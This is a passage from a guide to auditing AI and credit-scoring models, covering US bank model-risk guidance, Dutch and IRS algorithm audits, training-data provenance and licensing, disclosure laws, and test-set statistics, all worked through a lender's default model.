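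SR 26-2 replaced both SR 11-7, which had shaped model risk management in US banks since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The agencies now put more weight on matching the effort to the risk. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, based on its purpose and how much business depends on it, the bank may do little more than identify the model and watch for changes. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it.

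The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew several of its own documents at the same time. According to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), these include the examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. An auditor who cited that bulletin when reviewing models like the lender's now needs another criterion.

SR 26-2 is not an audit criterion in the strict sense, because the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. An auditor should therefore not write that a bank "breached SR 26-2". The firmer criterion is the bank's own policy, which may well make the same principles binding.

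Generative AI and AI agents fall outside the guidance because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems. The principles apply to other AI models, so at a large bank they would cover a default model like the lender's but not a chatbot that explains the bank's decisions to customers. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

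#### Suppliers' models and internal audit

A bank that buys a model may not receive its code, data or methodology, but the regulators still expect someone inside or outside the bank to validate it. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, keep comparing its outputs with outcomes, and document and justify any adjustments it makes for its own use. Comparing outputs with outcomes is the most practical of these, because the evidence comes from the bank's own customers and the supplier cannot withhold it.

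A validator tests whether the model works, while internal audit generally evaluates whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. If internal audit repeated the whole validation, it would use up scarce specialists and leave nobody to check the validators' work. An auditor might still re-perform a small part of it, such as recalculating one figure from the validation report to find out whether the validator did the work. If the figure is wrong, the auditor should question the rest of the report and usually send it back to the validators.

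#### The case for flexible guidance, and against it

The agencies defend the new approach by citing fifteen years of supervisory experience and feedback from the industry. They argue that the same model can pose different risks at two banks, so a practice that suits one may be wrong for the other. This argument is persuasive for a small bank with a few simple models. Even before the change, the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

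The counterargument is that a validator who wants to delay a profitable model is in a stronger position if an examiner might later criticise the bank for ignoring the objection. The agencies have now ruled out criticism for non-compliance alone, so the validator must rely more on internal policy and on senior managers who are willing to listen. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which leaves banks to write their own rules for the systems they have the least experience with. The guidance is too recent for much evidence on whether validation has become weaker in practice.

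### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

An early test of these methods on working systems took place in the Netherlands. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote its own framework in 2021 and linked each audit question to a risk. According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an account of that work, the Court held brainstorming sessions with officials, academics and other auditors to agree on what the terms meant. Consulting the organisations it would later audit also made it harder for them to dismiss the criteria as arbitrary.

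The Court then chose nine algorithms in current use, one from each of nine organisations, looking for those with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. They ranged from a simple tool that sends traffic fines to the right address to systems that partly automate decisions on housing benefit. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

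An auditor could find most of the failures without advanced statistics. The National Office for Identity Data used an algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs but could not verify for itself that the judgements were correct, which left a risk of discrimination. The office and the migration directorate had both outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when incidents are likely. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. In those organisations, a claim that nobody touched the test data before the final test could not get beyond grade 1.

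The responsible minister promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The Court also warned that withdrawing an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An auditor who recommends refusing a model should find out what will replace it.

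### Three audits of AI at the US tax agency

Three reports on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), published between May 2024 and March 2026, show more fully what happens after auditors ask a question.

#### 2024: models without complete instructions

The IRS audits a sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. For tax year 2019 it chose 4,000 returns by its traditional method and another 4,000 with the help of AI models. From tax year 2020 it used only the AI method. In *Tax Gap* (2024), GAO compared the documents on these models with the practices in its own framework and interviewed the officials responsible.

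They found that nobody could have run or updated the models from the documents alone. The finished technical documents required analysts to split the data before running the models but didn't describe how. Drafts described possible designs without recording which one the IRS had picked. No document explained how officials had set the risk levels the models used to sort returns. Officials said they had validated the models at the start, but they had no final procedure for validating later updates.

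When GAO asked why, officials replied that the project was still a pilot, that the redesign and the pandemic had disrupted their work, and that they wanted to see the 2019 results first. GAO pointed out that the IRS had already abandoned the old method and decided to continue with the new one. It warned that the models could run inconsistently from year to year and that staff who left could take their knowledge with them.

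While the draft report was with the IRS for comment, officials listed who was responsible for each step and documented the models' variables. Five of GAO's six recommendations concerned the AI models, and by April 2026 GAO had closed three of them as implemented. For one of the three, GAO had proposed time frames for updating the risk levels, but the IRS persuaded it that new data should trigger updates instead.

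The other two were only partly addressed. One was to document a process for validating updated models. The IRS had finished describing how its models ran, but officials said in May 2025 that work on the validation process was on hold because of competing priorities.

#### 2025: no proof of improvement

*The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), covers four models from a different group, which helps the IRS choose returns and issues for ordinary examinations. TIGTA's auditors asked how the IRS would tell whether the models did better or worse than the methods they replaced.

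The IRS had run pilots and tested models against historical audit results only before putting them into use, and it had no adequate process for evaluating them afterwards. One model had been picking out unusual corporate returns since March 2021, yet the division using it had no specific data on how examinations of those returns turned out. There were no results yet for a model aimed at large partnerships because the examinations had not closed.

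A third model, still in its pilot phase, produced more additional tax per hour of examination, but also more examinations that ended with no change to the return, which wasted more of compliant taxpayers' time. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy it, and further testing could not settle the question until managers decided how much weight to give each result.

The IRS agreed to all three of TIGTA's recommendations, including a plan for measuring whether the models delivered the expected benefits. Its agreement to the plan was subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

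#### 2026: systems missing from the inventory

In March 2026 GAO reviewed the IRS's inventory of AI uses, which had grown from 10 entries in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. The auditors checked whether staff had completed the required fields and whether the dates made sense. They found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, which would make it hard to judge later whether those uses had succeeded.

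The auditors could not find missing tools by reading the inventory alone, so they also read other documents and interviewed officials about tools that might belong there. They found that the inventory omitted several AI tools that the criminal investigation unit had obtained through contracts. GAO had previously found the same gap with ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities. The IRS officials in charge of that contract said they had not known the company was using AI.

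The causes included staff cuts and confusion about whether the rules covered contracted and law enforcement tools. The team responsible for AI governance had lost more than three-quarters of its people, suspended its quality reviews, and begun accepting partial entries because it considered some information better than none. Procurement staff had run some keyword searches but had not reviewed all existing contracts for AI, even though the IRS owned software that could help.

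The IRS issued a clearer policy in February 2026, while GAO's report was in draft, and agreed to all eight recommendations. In April GAO still listed every one as open and expected a formal update in the autumn.

The three reports cover different systems, so they can't be used to judge whether one model got better or worse, but they do show what made follow-up succeed. The IRS completed several documents within about 15 months of the 2024 report. It made slower progress on recommendations that called for continuing work, such as validating models after updates, and the staff who would have done much of that work were leaving.

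### Whether document review rewards good paperwork

Much of the auditing described so far consisted of reading documents and talking to people. A critic could object that this favours developers who write well. A poor model with excellent documentation might pass the audit, while a better model fails because its developers documented it badly. Developers will also learn to admit fewer failures if auditors count every admission against the model.

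The IRS case partly supports the objection. GAO closed its recommendation on data splits once the IRS had documented how it split the data. An analyst can now repeat the procedure, but the closure did not establish that the procedure was good or that the models selected more useful returns. There is also little evidence from elsewhere that a good file predicts a good model. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) presents an audit procedure focused on documentation, accountability and quality assurance, with pilots at two organisations. Two pilots can show that such a procedure is workable, but not that models that pass it behave better afterwards.

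However, documents can be strong evidence against a model even where they are weak evidence for it. TIGTA did not need to run code to establish that the IRS lacked results from its corporate model, and the Dutch auditors did not need to test passport photographs to find that the responsible office could not verify its algorithm's judgements. Each organisation was relying on a claim it could not support, which would have been a problem even if the claim was true.

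Records also make stronger tests possible. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability in *Can AI be Auditable?* as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. A model with no saved versions, list of test data or change log may work well, but an outsider can't repeat its tests.

So the objection holds only for the model's behaviour, not for the rest of the audit. A document cannot establish that a model catches 70% of defaults, because that is a fact about what the model does. Permission to use data is set out in contracts, licences and laws, and running the model would not reveal whether the credit bureau allowed its histories to be used for training. Auditors also need the file to find out who approved the model and what they knew at the time.

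### What access to outputs, models and data adds

To check beyond the documents, an auditor needs evidence that the developers did not write for the audit. The least intrusive kind is a file of the model's past outputs with the eventual outcomes. With the lender's 10,000 predictions, an auditor can recalculate every metric, both overall and for any group. If the model missed all 80 defaults among applicants with short credit histories, the auditor could find this within minutes, even if the model card described accuracy as only "slightly lower". But the auditor still relies on the lender to supply the real predictions from the right version of the model.

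Running the model removes some of that dependence. The auditor can confirm that version 2 produces the recorded predictions, and can also submit cases the developers never tried. For example, the auditor can change a single detail in a real application, such as the length of the credit history, and see whether the flag changes. Under GAO's procedures for assessing performance, auditors collect the model and its code and run their own test cases.

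Auditors can answer other questions by examining the training data. GAO advises them to sample the data, check the records for accuracy and completeness, and do their own statistical analysis instead of accepting the organisation's assessment. For the lender, a sample would show whether the bureau's histories match the types of record listed in the contract. Comparing the full lists of training and test loans would show whether any loan appears in both, which the model's outputs alone could not prove.

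Each kind of access has drawbacks. Loan files contain personal information, so the auditor may have to work on the lender's computers and take away only totals. A supplier may reasonably worry about copies of its model. Computing time and specialist staff are expensive. The simulations by Goyal and colleagues suggested that inspecting a model's internals matters most when the auditor suspects deliberate deception. For a routine check of performance, past outputs and the ability to run new cases will usually be enough.

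A buyer should obtain access before buying the model. GAO recommends that contracts with suppliers provide for access to data, models and parameters so that oversight is possible. The two Dutch agencies that had not settled responsibilities with their contractors show how easily a public body can omit such terms. If the lender had bought its model and the supplier refused all other access, the lender could still save each prediction when the model made it and record the loan's outcome. A year later, its auditor would have a test set that the supplier had never seen.

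## Who owned the training data

In a governance record, the "owner" of a dataset can mean the rights holder, who can permit or forbid its use, for example under copyright. It can also mean the accountable owner, the named person in the organisation who answers for the dataset, whoever holds the rights. An auditor needs both names because the rights holder's terms determine whether the developers had permission to train on the data, and the accountable owner should have read those terms and has to act when they change.

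A record can easily name the person responsible for a dataset without saying where the data came from, or the reverse. The lender's data catalogue, for example, has the entry "Owner: head of collections" beside the credit bureau's repayment histories. The head of collections, the department that deals with late payments, does answer for this dataset, but the entry leaves out the bureau that sold the histories and the other lenders that supplied them. In the opposite case, a developer downloads a public dataset and saves a copy of its licence, but makes nobody responsible for the data. If someone later asks the company to remove their data, no one has the job of replying.

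The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a set of audit procedures from an industry body, covers both meanings of ownership in one control. Auditors check that the developer keeps a list of data owners and the records each is responsible for. They also review ownership agreements, licensing terms and usage restrictions for outside datasets, and check whether the developer tracks ownership when it combines or transforms data. However, the control applies only to personal and sensitive data, so an auditor who followed it literally could skip a dataset of a million copyrighted news articles.

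### What to ask about each dataset

| Subject | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who created the data, and how did it reach you? | Delivery files, invoices, logs of web scraping |
| Licence | Who gave permission, and did they have the right to give it? | The original licence or contract, with its date |
| Permitted purpose | Does the permission cover training a model and using it commercially? | The clause on use |
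| Personal data | What did you tell people about this use, and what is your legal basis for it? | Privacy notices from the time of collection, any consent forms |
| Later transfers | Who has received the data since, and on what terms? | Transfer logs, contracts with suppliers who handle the data |
| Synthetic data | Which model generated it, from what source data and under whose terms? | Generation logs, the terms in force on that date |
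| Deletion | When must you delete the data, and which models have you trained on it? | Retention schedule, deletion logs, a list of models for each dataset |

A developer without consent forms may still have used personal data lawfully, because consent is only one possible legal basis. EU law, for instance, lets an organisation process personal data for a legitimate interest unless people's own rights and interests override it. The auditor should ask which basis the developers relied on and then read the privacy notice. The Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to look for a record of each dataset's approved purposes and an assessment of whether a new use is compatible with them.

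Synthetic data can carry restrictions from the model that produced it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) found in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that OpenAI's terms of use were the second most common set of conditions in their sample of text datasets, at 12.3%. Those terms barred customers from using the outputs to develop competing models. They are a contract, so they may not bind someone who downloads the outputs from a third party and never agreed to them. This is disputed, so an auditor should record it as an open legal risk. The terms on the source data may also apply to synthetic data. If the lender generated artificial borrowers from the bureau's histories, the bureau's contract might well restrict those too.

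Deletion is difficult because erasing a file does not change a model that has already learned from it. The Cloud Security Alliance expects developers to remove a person's data from trained models on request only "where technically feasible", but it expects them to be able to identify every model that might contain that data. A developer that cannot produce such a list cannot show that it has fully handled a deletion request.

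### A provenance check on the lender's model

The auditor starts by listing every dataset used to train the model. The lender's model card lists two, its own loans and the bureau's histories. The auditor checks the card against the files the training code reads and the invoices from data suppliers, and here all three agree. A file that the code reads but the card omits would be a finding.

With two datasets, the auditor can examine both. If a developer had several hundred, the auditor would examine the largest, those containing personal data and a random selection of the rest. The auditor also picks 60 of the 70,000 training loans at random and traces each one to the application form in the lender's files and the history in the bureau's original delivery. All 60 match. If 5% of the records had come from somewhere else, a sample of 60 would have missed them all less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰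 ≈ 0.046), so the true share is probably lower.

A good provenance record can speed up this tracing. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend storing cryptographic hashes at several points in the data's history. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If the bureau's hash for its delivery matches the lender's, the auditor can tell the files are identical without comparing them line by line.

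GAO's question on data sources would be largely answered by now, but the auditor still has to compare the recorded licence with the original. The model card claims "a valid licence for all purchased data". The auditor requests the signed contract from the lender and a second copy from the bureau, in case the two parties have amended it. The licence is genuine, current and paid for. Its clause on use reads:

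> The Licensee may use the Data to manage the accounts of its existing customers, including setting credit limits and recovering overdue payments.

Training a model to judge future applicants is not managing an existing customer's account. The developers might reply that predicting default helps with account management in a broad sense, and the auditor should not settle that argument alone. When asked in writing, the bureau answers that it sells permission to develop models separately and that the lender never bought it. The lender's lawyers may still disagree, but the credit committee now knows that the rights holder objects.

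Finally, the auditor confirms the accountable owner by talking to the person named. The head of collections bought the histories in 2021 to deal with late accounts. The modelling team copied them in 2024 without asking. Under another Cloud Security Alliance control, developers should get the data owner's authorisation before copying live business data into a development environment. An email to the head of collections would probably have revealed the restriction before anyone built the model.

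| | Lender's own loans | Bureau's repayment histories |
|---|---|---|
| Rights holder | The lender | The bureau, and possibly the lenders that supplied it |
| People with privacy rights | Borrowers | Borrowers |
| Accountable owner | Head of lending | Head of collections |
| Permitted use | Assessing applications and improving how the lender assesses them (privacy notice) | Managing existing customers' accounts (contract) |
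| Does this cover training? | Yes, if the notice meets local privacy law | No, according to the bureau |

The lender can buy permission to develop models from the bureau's histories, as long as the permission covers version 2 as well as future versions. It can also retrain the model without the histories. Retraining would make the existing test results obsolete, because they all describe a model trained on those histories. Deleting the histories from the lender's computers would not solve the problem, because version 2 would still contain what it learned from them.

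### What audits of dataset licences have found

The lender could at least ask the bureau what its contract meant. Developers who download public datasets usually rely on the licence label on a hosting site, and researchers have found those labels unreliable.

In 2023, Longpre and colleagues audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to follow instructions. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence reported on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, and in the research literature. They identified the type of any licence that the dataset's authors had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code, and classified it by whether it allowed commercial use, required attribution, or required people to share adaptations on the same terms. Where a dataset had several licences, they applied the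 strictest. They also recorded each dataset's creators and the original sources of its text.

The three hosting sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. When annotators traced the datasets, they could not find a licence for about 31%. The other datasets with no licence listed did have one, but a developer relying on the site would not have seen it.

The more dangerous errors were licence labels that were too permissive. Longpre and colleagues reported these for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These rates include blank labels on datasets whose creators had restricted their use. Of the 432 datasets whose creators had limited them to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face labelled 122 (28%) as open to commercial use, which would have actively misled a company relying on the label. Contributors often seem to have mistaken the code's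 licence for the data's.

The audit's measurements of those sites are now mainly of historical interest, but its method and one of its caveats are still useful. The annotators recorded the licences that dataset creators claimed to offer and assumed that the creators had the right to grant them, although many had compiled text that other people wrote. An auditor who finds a clear licence on a collection of newspaper articles should still ask whether the newspapers agreed to it.

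Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined a different weakness, work that has a licence label but lacks the documents the licence requires. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 let people reuse work freely if they pass on the licence text and the relevant copyright notices. The researchers traced datasets on Hugging Face to models trained on them, and those models to applications on GitHub. They found 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a permissive label, and used software to search the files for the required documents.

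| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number examined | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Had both the licence text and a copyright notice | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

Of the datasets, 96.5% lacked the full licence text. Even among models trained on datasets with complete documents, only about 28% kept the notice. Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence, leaving the user without permission.

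That risk is real but less serious than the lender's, because someone who labels their own dataset "MIT" presumably wants others to use it, whereas the bureau's contract covers a different use. The auditor should still ask for a saved copy of the licence text and the download date, because the label on a website can change.

The models in this study were also relatively well documented. Jewitt and colleagues began with 152,246 models, mostly ones that at least one Hugging Face user had "liked", and could link only 39,942 of them, about 26%, to an identifiable training dataset. An outsider could not check the training data's licence for the rest.

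### What developers have to publish

When disclosure was voluntary, it varied between models. The US government review *AI System Disclosures* (NTIA, 2024) contrasts two models from Meta. The card for the first LLaMA gave percentages for each source, such as 4.5% from GitHub. The card for Llama 2 described only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". Anyone can read publicly available data, but its owners may not have permitted its use for training.

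#### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It covers systems released to Californians since 2022, including free ones. The lender's default model generates nothing, so the law does not apply to it. The text of the statute, available from the legal database Counsel Stack, lists twelve topics. Several bear directly on ownership:

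- the "sources or owners of the datasets";
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent;
- whether they include personal information;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

Because the first item uses "or", a developer could name a website as the source without identifying anyone who holds rights in its contents. The required disclosure is also a "high-level summary", so the law does not expressly require a list of individual works.

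*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes what OpenAI and xAI published. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, including public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI also lists broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. These categories are too broad for an illustrator to find out whether either company used a particular drawing. QuillBot, which makes writing software, arranges its disclosure under eleven questions that follow the statute closely. None of them is about who owned the data, and the closest is "How was your training data acquired?"

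xAI sued to block the law in December 2025 and published its summary the next day. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains, the judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. The company came closest on free speech, where the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win, though not the likelihood needed to block the law.

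xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision ten days later, Popular AI reports, so the duty remained in force. xAI says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the summaries help people compare systems and see where biases might come from. AI researchers supporting the state, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), added that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information and copyrighted or illegal material.

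The trade-secret argument is weak for summaries as broad as those companies have published so far, because competitors can learn little from them. Rights holders can't learn much more.

#### The EU's public summary

In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for the training-data summary that the AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models. Providers name the large public datasets they used and describe other sources, including licensed data, user data and synthetic data. For material scraped from the web, they list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

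A list of domains is more useful to rights holders than a phrase like "public internet data", because a newspaper can look for its own site. But the list does not show which articles the provider copied or whether the newspaper agreed, and a small site outside the top 10% may not appear. An auditor can use the summary as a starting list to compare with the developer's internal files.

### What a bad answer can cost

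In the United States, developers who trained on copyrighted work without permission usually rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Courts decide fair use case by case. Jewitt and colleagues note that recent disputes have depended largely on whether the new product competes with the original and whether training retains copies of the original.

Two federal judges in California found in June 2025 that AI companies' training on books was fair use. One ruled for Meta but said such copying will often be illegal. The 13 authors who lost have since asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The other judge ruled for Anthropic on training but not on the pirated books it had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. An auditor should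 therefore ask how the developer obtained and used each copy.

Jewitt and colleagues contrast Meta's case with an earlier decision, from February 2025, in which a federal district court in Delaware rejected ROSS Intelligence's fair use defence for training a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival service. The judge pointed out that the tool was not generative AI, so the decision did not settle whether training generative AI is fair use. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have since filed three suits alleging that the companies behind Grok used pirated books.

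Fair use would not protect the lender, because it is a defence against copyright infringement and the bureau's claim would be for breach of contract. The bureau could seek damages or stop supplying data, which might hurt the lender more than losing one model.

Regulators can also order a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did this in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage app company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the facial recognition models and algorithms it had built from users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children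 without their parents' permission.

Both orders came from settlements, so they do not show what the FTC could win against a company that contested the case. Each also concerned data from the company's own users, which the company could identify. Deleting a large language model because of a small part of its training data would be a much more drastic remedy. But even a modest order requires the company to know which models it built from the data, so the record should list the models built from each dataset.

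### Web data and bought models

Ownership is hardest to establish for data scraped from the web. A collection of a billion pages can have millions of rights holders, many of them anonymous, and a single page may contain a journalist's text, an agency's photograph and readers' comments. Goodwin (2025), a law firm advising developers on AB 2013, warns that some of this material may lack clear provenance or licensing. No developer could produce a contract for each page, so an auditor who required one would fail every model trained on scraped data without learning how those models differ.

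The auditor can ask when the developer scraped each site, whether it recorded the site's terms at the time, and whether it bypassed paywalls or used known pirate libraries. EU law lets rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining, so the auditor can also ask how the scraper detected opt-outs and what happened when one arrived after training. To test the answers, the auditor can choose 50 sites known to have opted out and search the training data for pages collected from them after they opted out. Finding none would show that the developer followed its process, but the legal status of the remaining pages would still depend on the courts.

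Some data has no copyright owner, because US copyright does not protect bare facts, such as the date a borrower missed a payment. Privacy law or a contract may still restrict the use of such data, as with the bureau's histories. An auditor who is told that nobody owns the data should therefore check for these other restrictions.

Suppose the lender bought a base language model from a supplier and adapted it to read applicants' bank statements. The lender could document the statements it used for the adaptation, but not the supplier's original training data, which the supplier's public summary would probably describe only in broad categories. Whether AB 2013 covers systems a developer licenses from someone else is also unsettled, according to PPC Land's account of the March ruling.

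The lender would then have to rely on its contract. It could ask the supplier to state that it had the right to use its training data, to report any legal claims about that data, and to cover the lender's losses if a claim succeeded. On the grading scale used earlier, the supplier's statement would reach only grade 1 or 2, however senior the person who signed it. The promise to cover losses would help if the supplier could afford to pay. But it would not replace the model if a court or regulator ordered the supplier to withdraw it, so the lender also needs a plan for processing applications without the model.

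## Which datasets stand behind the performance figures

The lender's auditor has repeated the calculation behind the 91.2% accuracy figure and found no error. The auditor still has to find out which loans the lender tested the model on, how loans were labelled as defaulted, and whether the result would hold for next month's applicants. This means tracing the figure back to the data, settings and software that produced it.

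### Tracing the 91.2%

| Item | What the auditor finds | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A saved list of 10,000 loan numbers | Without the list, nobody can repeat the test |
| Version | Outcomes copied from the payments system on 20 January 2025 | Later corrections in that system would change the result |
| Date range | Loans issued from January 2021 to December 2023 | The newest loans may not have had time to default |
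| Split | A script assigned loans to the three sets at random | Two loans to one borrower can land in different sets |
| Labels | "Default" means three missed payments in the first twelve months | Another definition would produce a different number of defaults |
| Decision threshold | The model flagged loans with a predicted risk of 20% or more | The lender may use another threshold in practice |
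| Test software | A scoring script that replaces missing incomes with the average | The live system may treat missing incomes differently |

The dates are consistent, because a loan issued in December 2023 completed its first twelve months in December 2024, shortly before the developers copied the outcomes.

Since the threshold changed in April 2025, the lender should quote the 91.2% only together with the 20% threshold.

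### Who chose, used and labelled the test set

Developers who pick test cases by hand can favour easy ones, even without meaning to. The lender used a script instead, so the auditor can rerun it with the same seed (the number that fixes the random choices) and check that it selects the same 10,000 loans. The auditor can also ask whether the developers tried several seeds and kept the one with the best score.

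A test set also becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between models. Suppose they tested 20 models on the same 1,000 loans, and each model would be correct for about 90% of new applicants. Some would score above 90% by chance. If their errors were independent, the best score would average about 91.8%, even though no model was better than the others. Models trained on the same data tend to share mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller. Partnership on AI suggests documenting how the developers built the test set and whether they drew a new one each time they trained the model. The auditor can check this documentation against the scoring script's logs, which should list every run.

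Labels need a separate check. The lender's payments system automatically counts missed payments, but not payments that staff have agreed to postpone. A borrower who could not pay for six months and obtained a payment holiday would appear in the test set as a good borrower. The auditor could pull the files of 100 borrowers labelled as good and see how many were in serious difficulty.

Well-known datasets have label errors too. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimated error rate of 5% for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image models. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a model that gets every case right will score only 95%. In chatbot tests, another language model often does the labelling by judging the answers. In MT-Bench, one such test, the judge GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about 80% of the time, so a small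 difference between two chatbots' scores could come from the judge.

### How much a score could vary by chance

A different random set of loans would have produced a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the model's true accuracy in about 95% of repeated samples.

Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The usual approximation gives

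90% ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 90% ± 1.9 percentage points,

or about 88% to 92%.

Now suppose the developers report 92% accuracy for a subgroup, such as applicants over 70, based on 23 correct answers out of 25. The same formula gives a range of 81% to 103%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula works better for small samples. With p as the observed share, n as the number of cases and z as 1.96, the limits are

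(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The subgroup's score is 92% (23 out of 25), which is higher than the overall 90%. But the 95% confidence interval for the subgroup runs from about 75% to 98%, so the model could easily be much worse for these applicants. A model card that lists both percentages without the number of cases would hide this.

The relevant number of cases depends on the metric. The lender's accuracy is measured on 10,000 loans, so its interval is narrow, 90.6% to 91.8%. The 70% sensitivity is measured only on the 800 loans that defaulted, so its interval is wider, about 67% to 73%. If the model had also caught 70% of the 80 defaults among applicants with short credit histories, the interval for that group would be about 59% to 79%.

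These intervals account only for random sampling error. They would be just as narrow if the labels were wrong or the loans came from the wrong years.

### Why the mix of cases changes precision

Precision falls when defaults are rarer, and the drop can be very large. Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and test it on two sets of 10,000 loans:

| | Half the borrowers default | 2% of borrowers default |
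|---|---:|---:|
| Defaults | 5,000 | 200 |
| Defaults flagged | 4,500 | 180 |
| Good loans flagged | 500 | 980 |
| Precision | 90% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The model recognises each kind of borrower equally well in both columns. But where only 2% default, there are 9,800 good borrowers, and wrongly flagging a tenth of them produces 980 false flags, far more than the 200 defaults there are to find. Staff who had read "90% precision" in the model card would discover that five out of six flags were wrong.

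Developers have a good reason to build half-and-half test sets. When defaults are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to measure sensitivity well. The mistake is to quote the precision from such a set as if it applied to real applicants. An auditor can correct it without new data by using the default rate the lender actually expects:

precision = (sensitivity × default rate) / (sensitivity × default rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − default rate)).

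The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same among real applicants, which the auditor has to check separately.

### Discrimination and calibration

The metrics so far all depend on a threshold. Developers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC), which doesn't depend on one. It measures discrimination, meaning how well the model ranks people by risk. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen good borrower. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

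Suppose two borrowers who defaulted had predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and three who repaid had 20%, 8% and 5%. Pairing each defaulter with each borrower who repaid gives six pairs. The model gives the defaulter the higher risk in five of them, all except 12% against 20%, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Calibration means that predicted risks match what happens. Among borrowers to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk of default, about 10% default. If the developers halved every predicted risk, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but the model would underestimate the risk of default by half.

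The lender's auditor can check calibration from the saved predictions. Suppose the 1,200 flagged loans had an average predicted risk of 30%. That average implies 360 defaults, but 560 of the loans defaulted. If the lender only uses the flags to decide which applications staff should read, the underestimate may do little harm. If it also uses the predicted risks to set interest rates, it is charging these borrowers too little.

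An AUC therefore needs other figures beside it, as *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for detecting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), points out for hospital alerts. Hospitals also need the sensitivity and precision at the alert threshold, because these determine how many patients with sepsis the alert misses and how many false alarms staff answer.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model gets information during testing that it should not have, or would not have in real use. In the simplest case, the same loan appears in both the training and test sets, but other kinds of leakage are harder to spot.

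Suppose the lender's loan table has a field for employment status. When a borrower falls behind and reports losing their job, collections staff change the field from "employed" to "unemployed". The developers trained and tested the model on the current table, so for some borrowers the data included information from months after the application.

Suppose staff had changed the employment status of 240 borrowers in the test set, all of whom defaulted, and version 2 flagged every one. The auditor restores the original status from the application forms and runs version 2 again. It now flags only 40 of them.

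| | Current table | Status at application |
|---|---:|---:|
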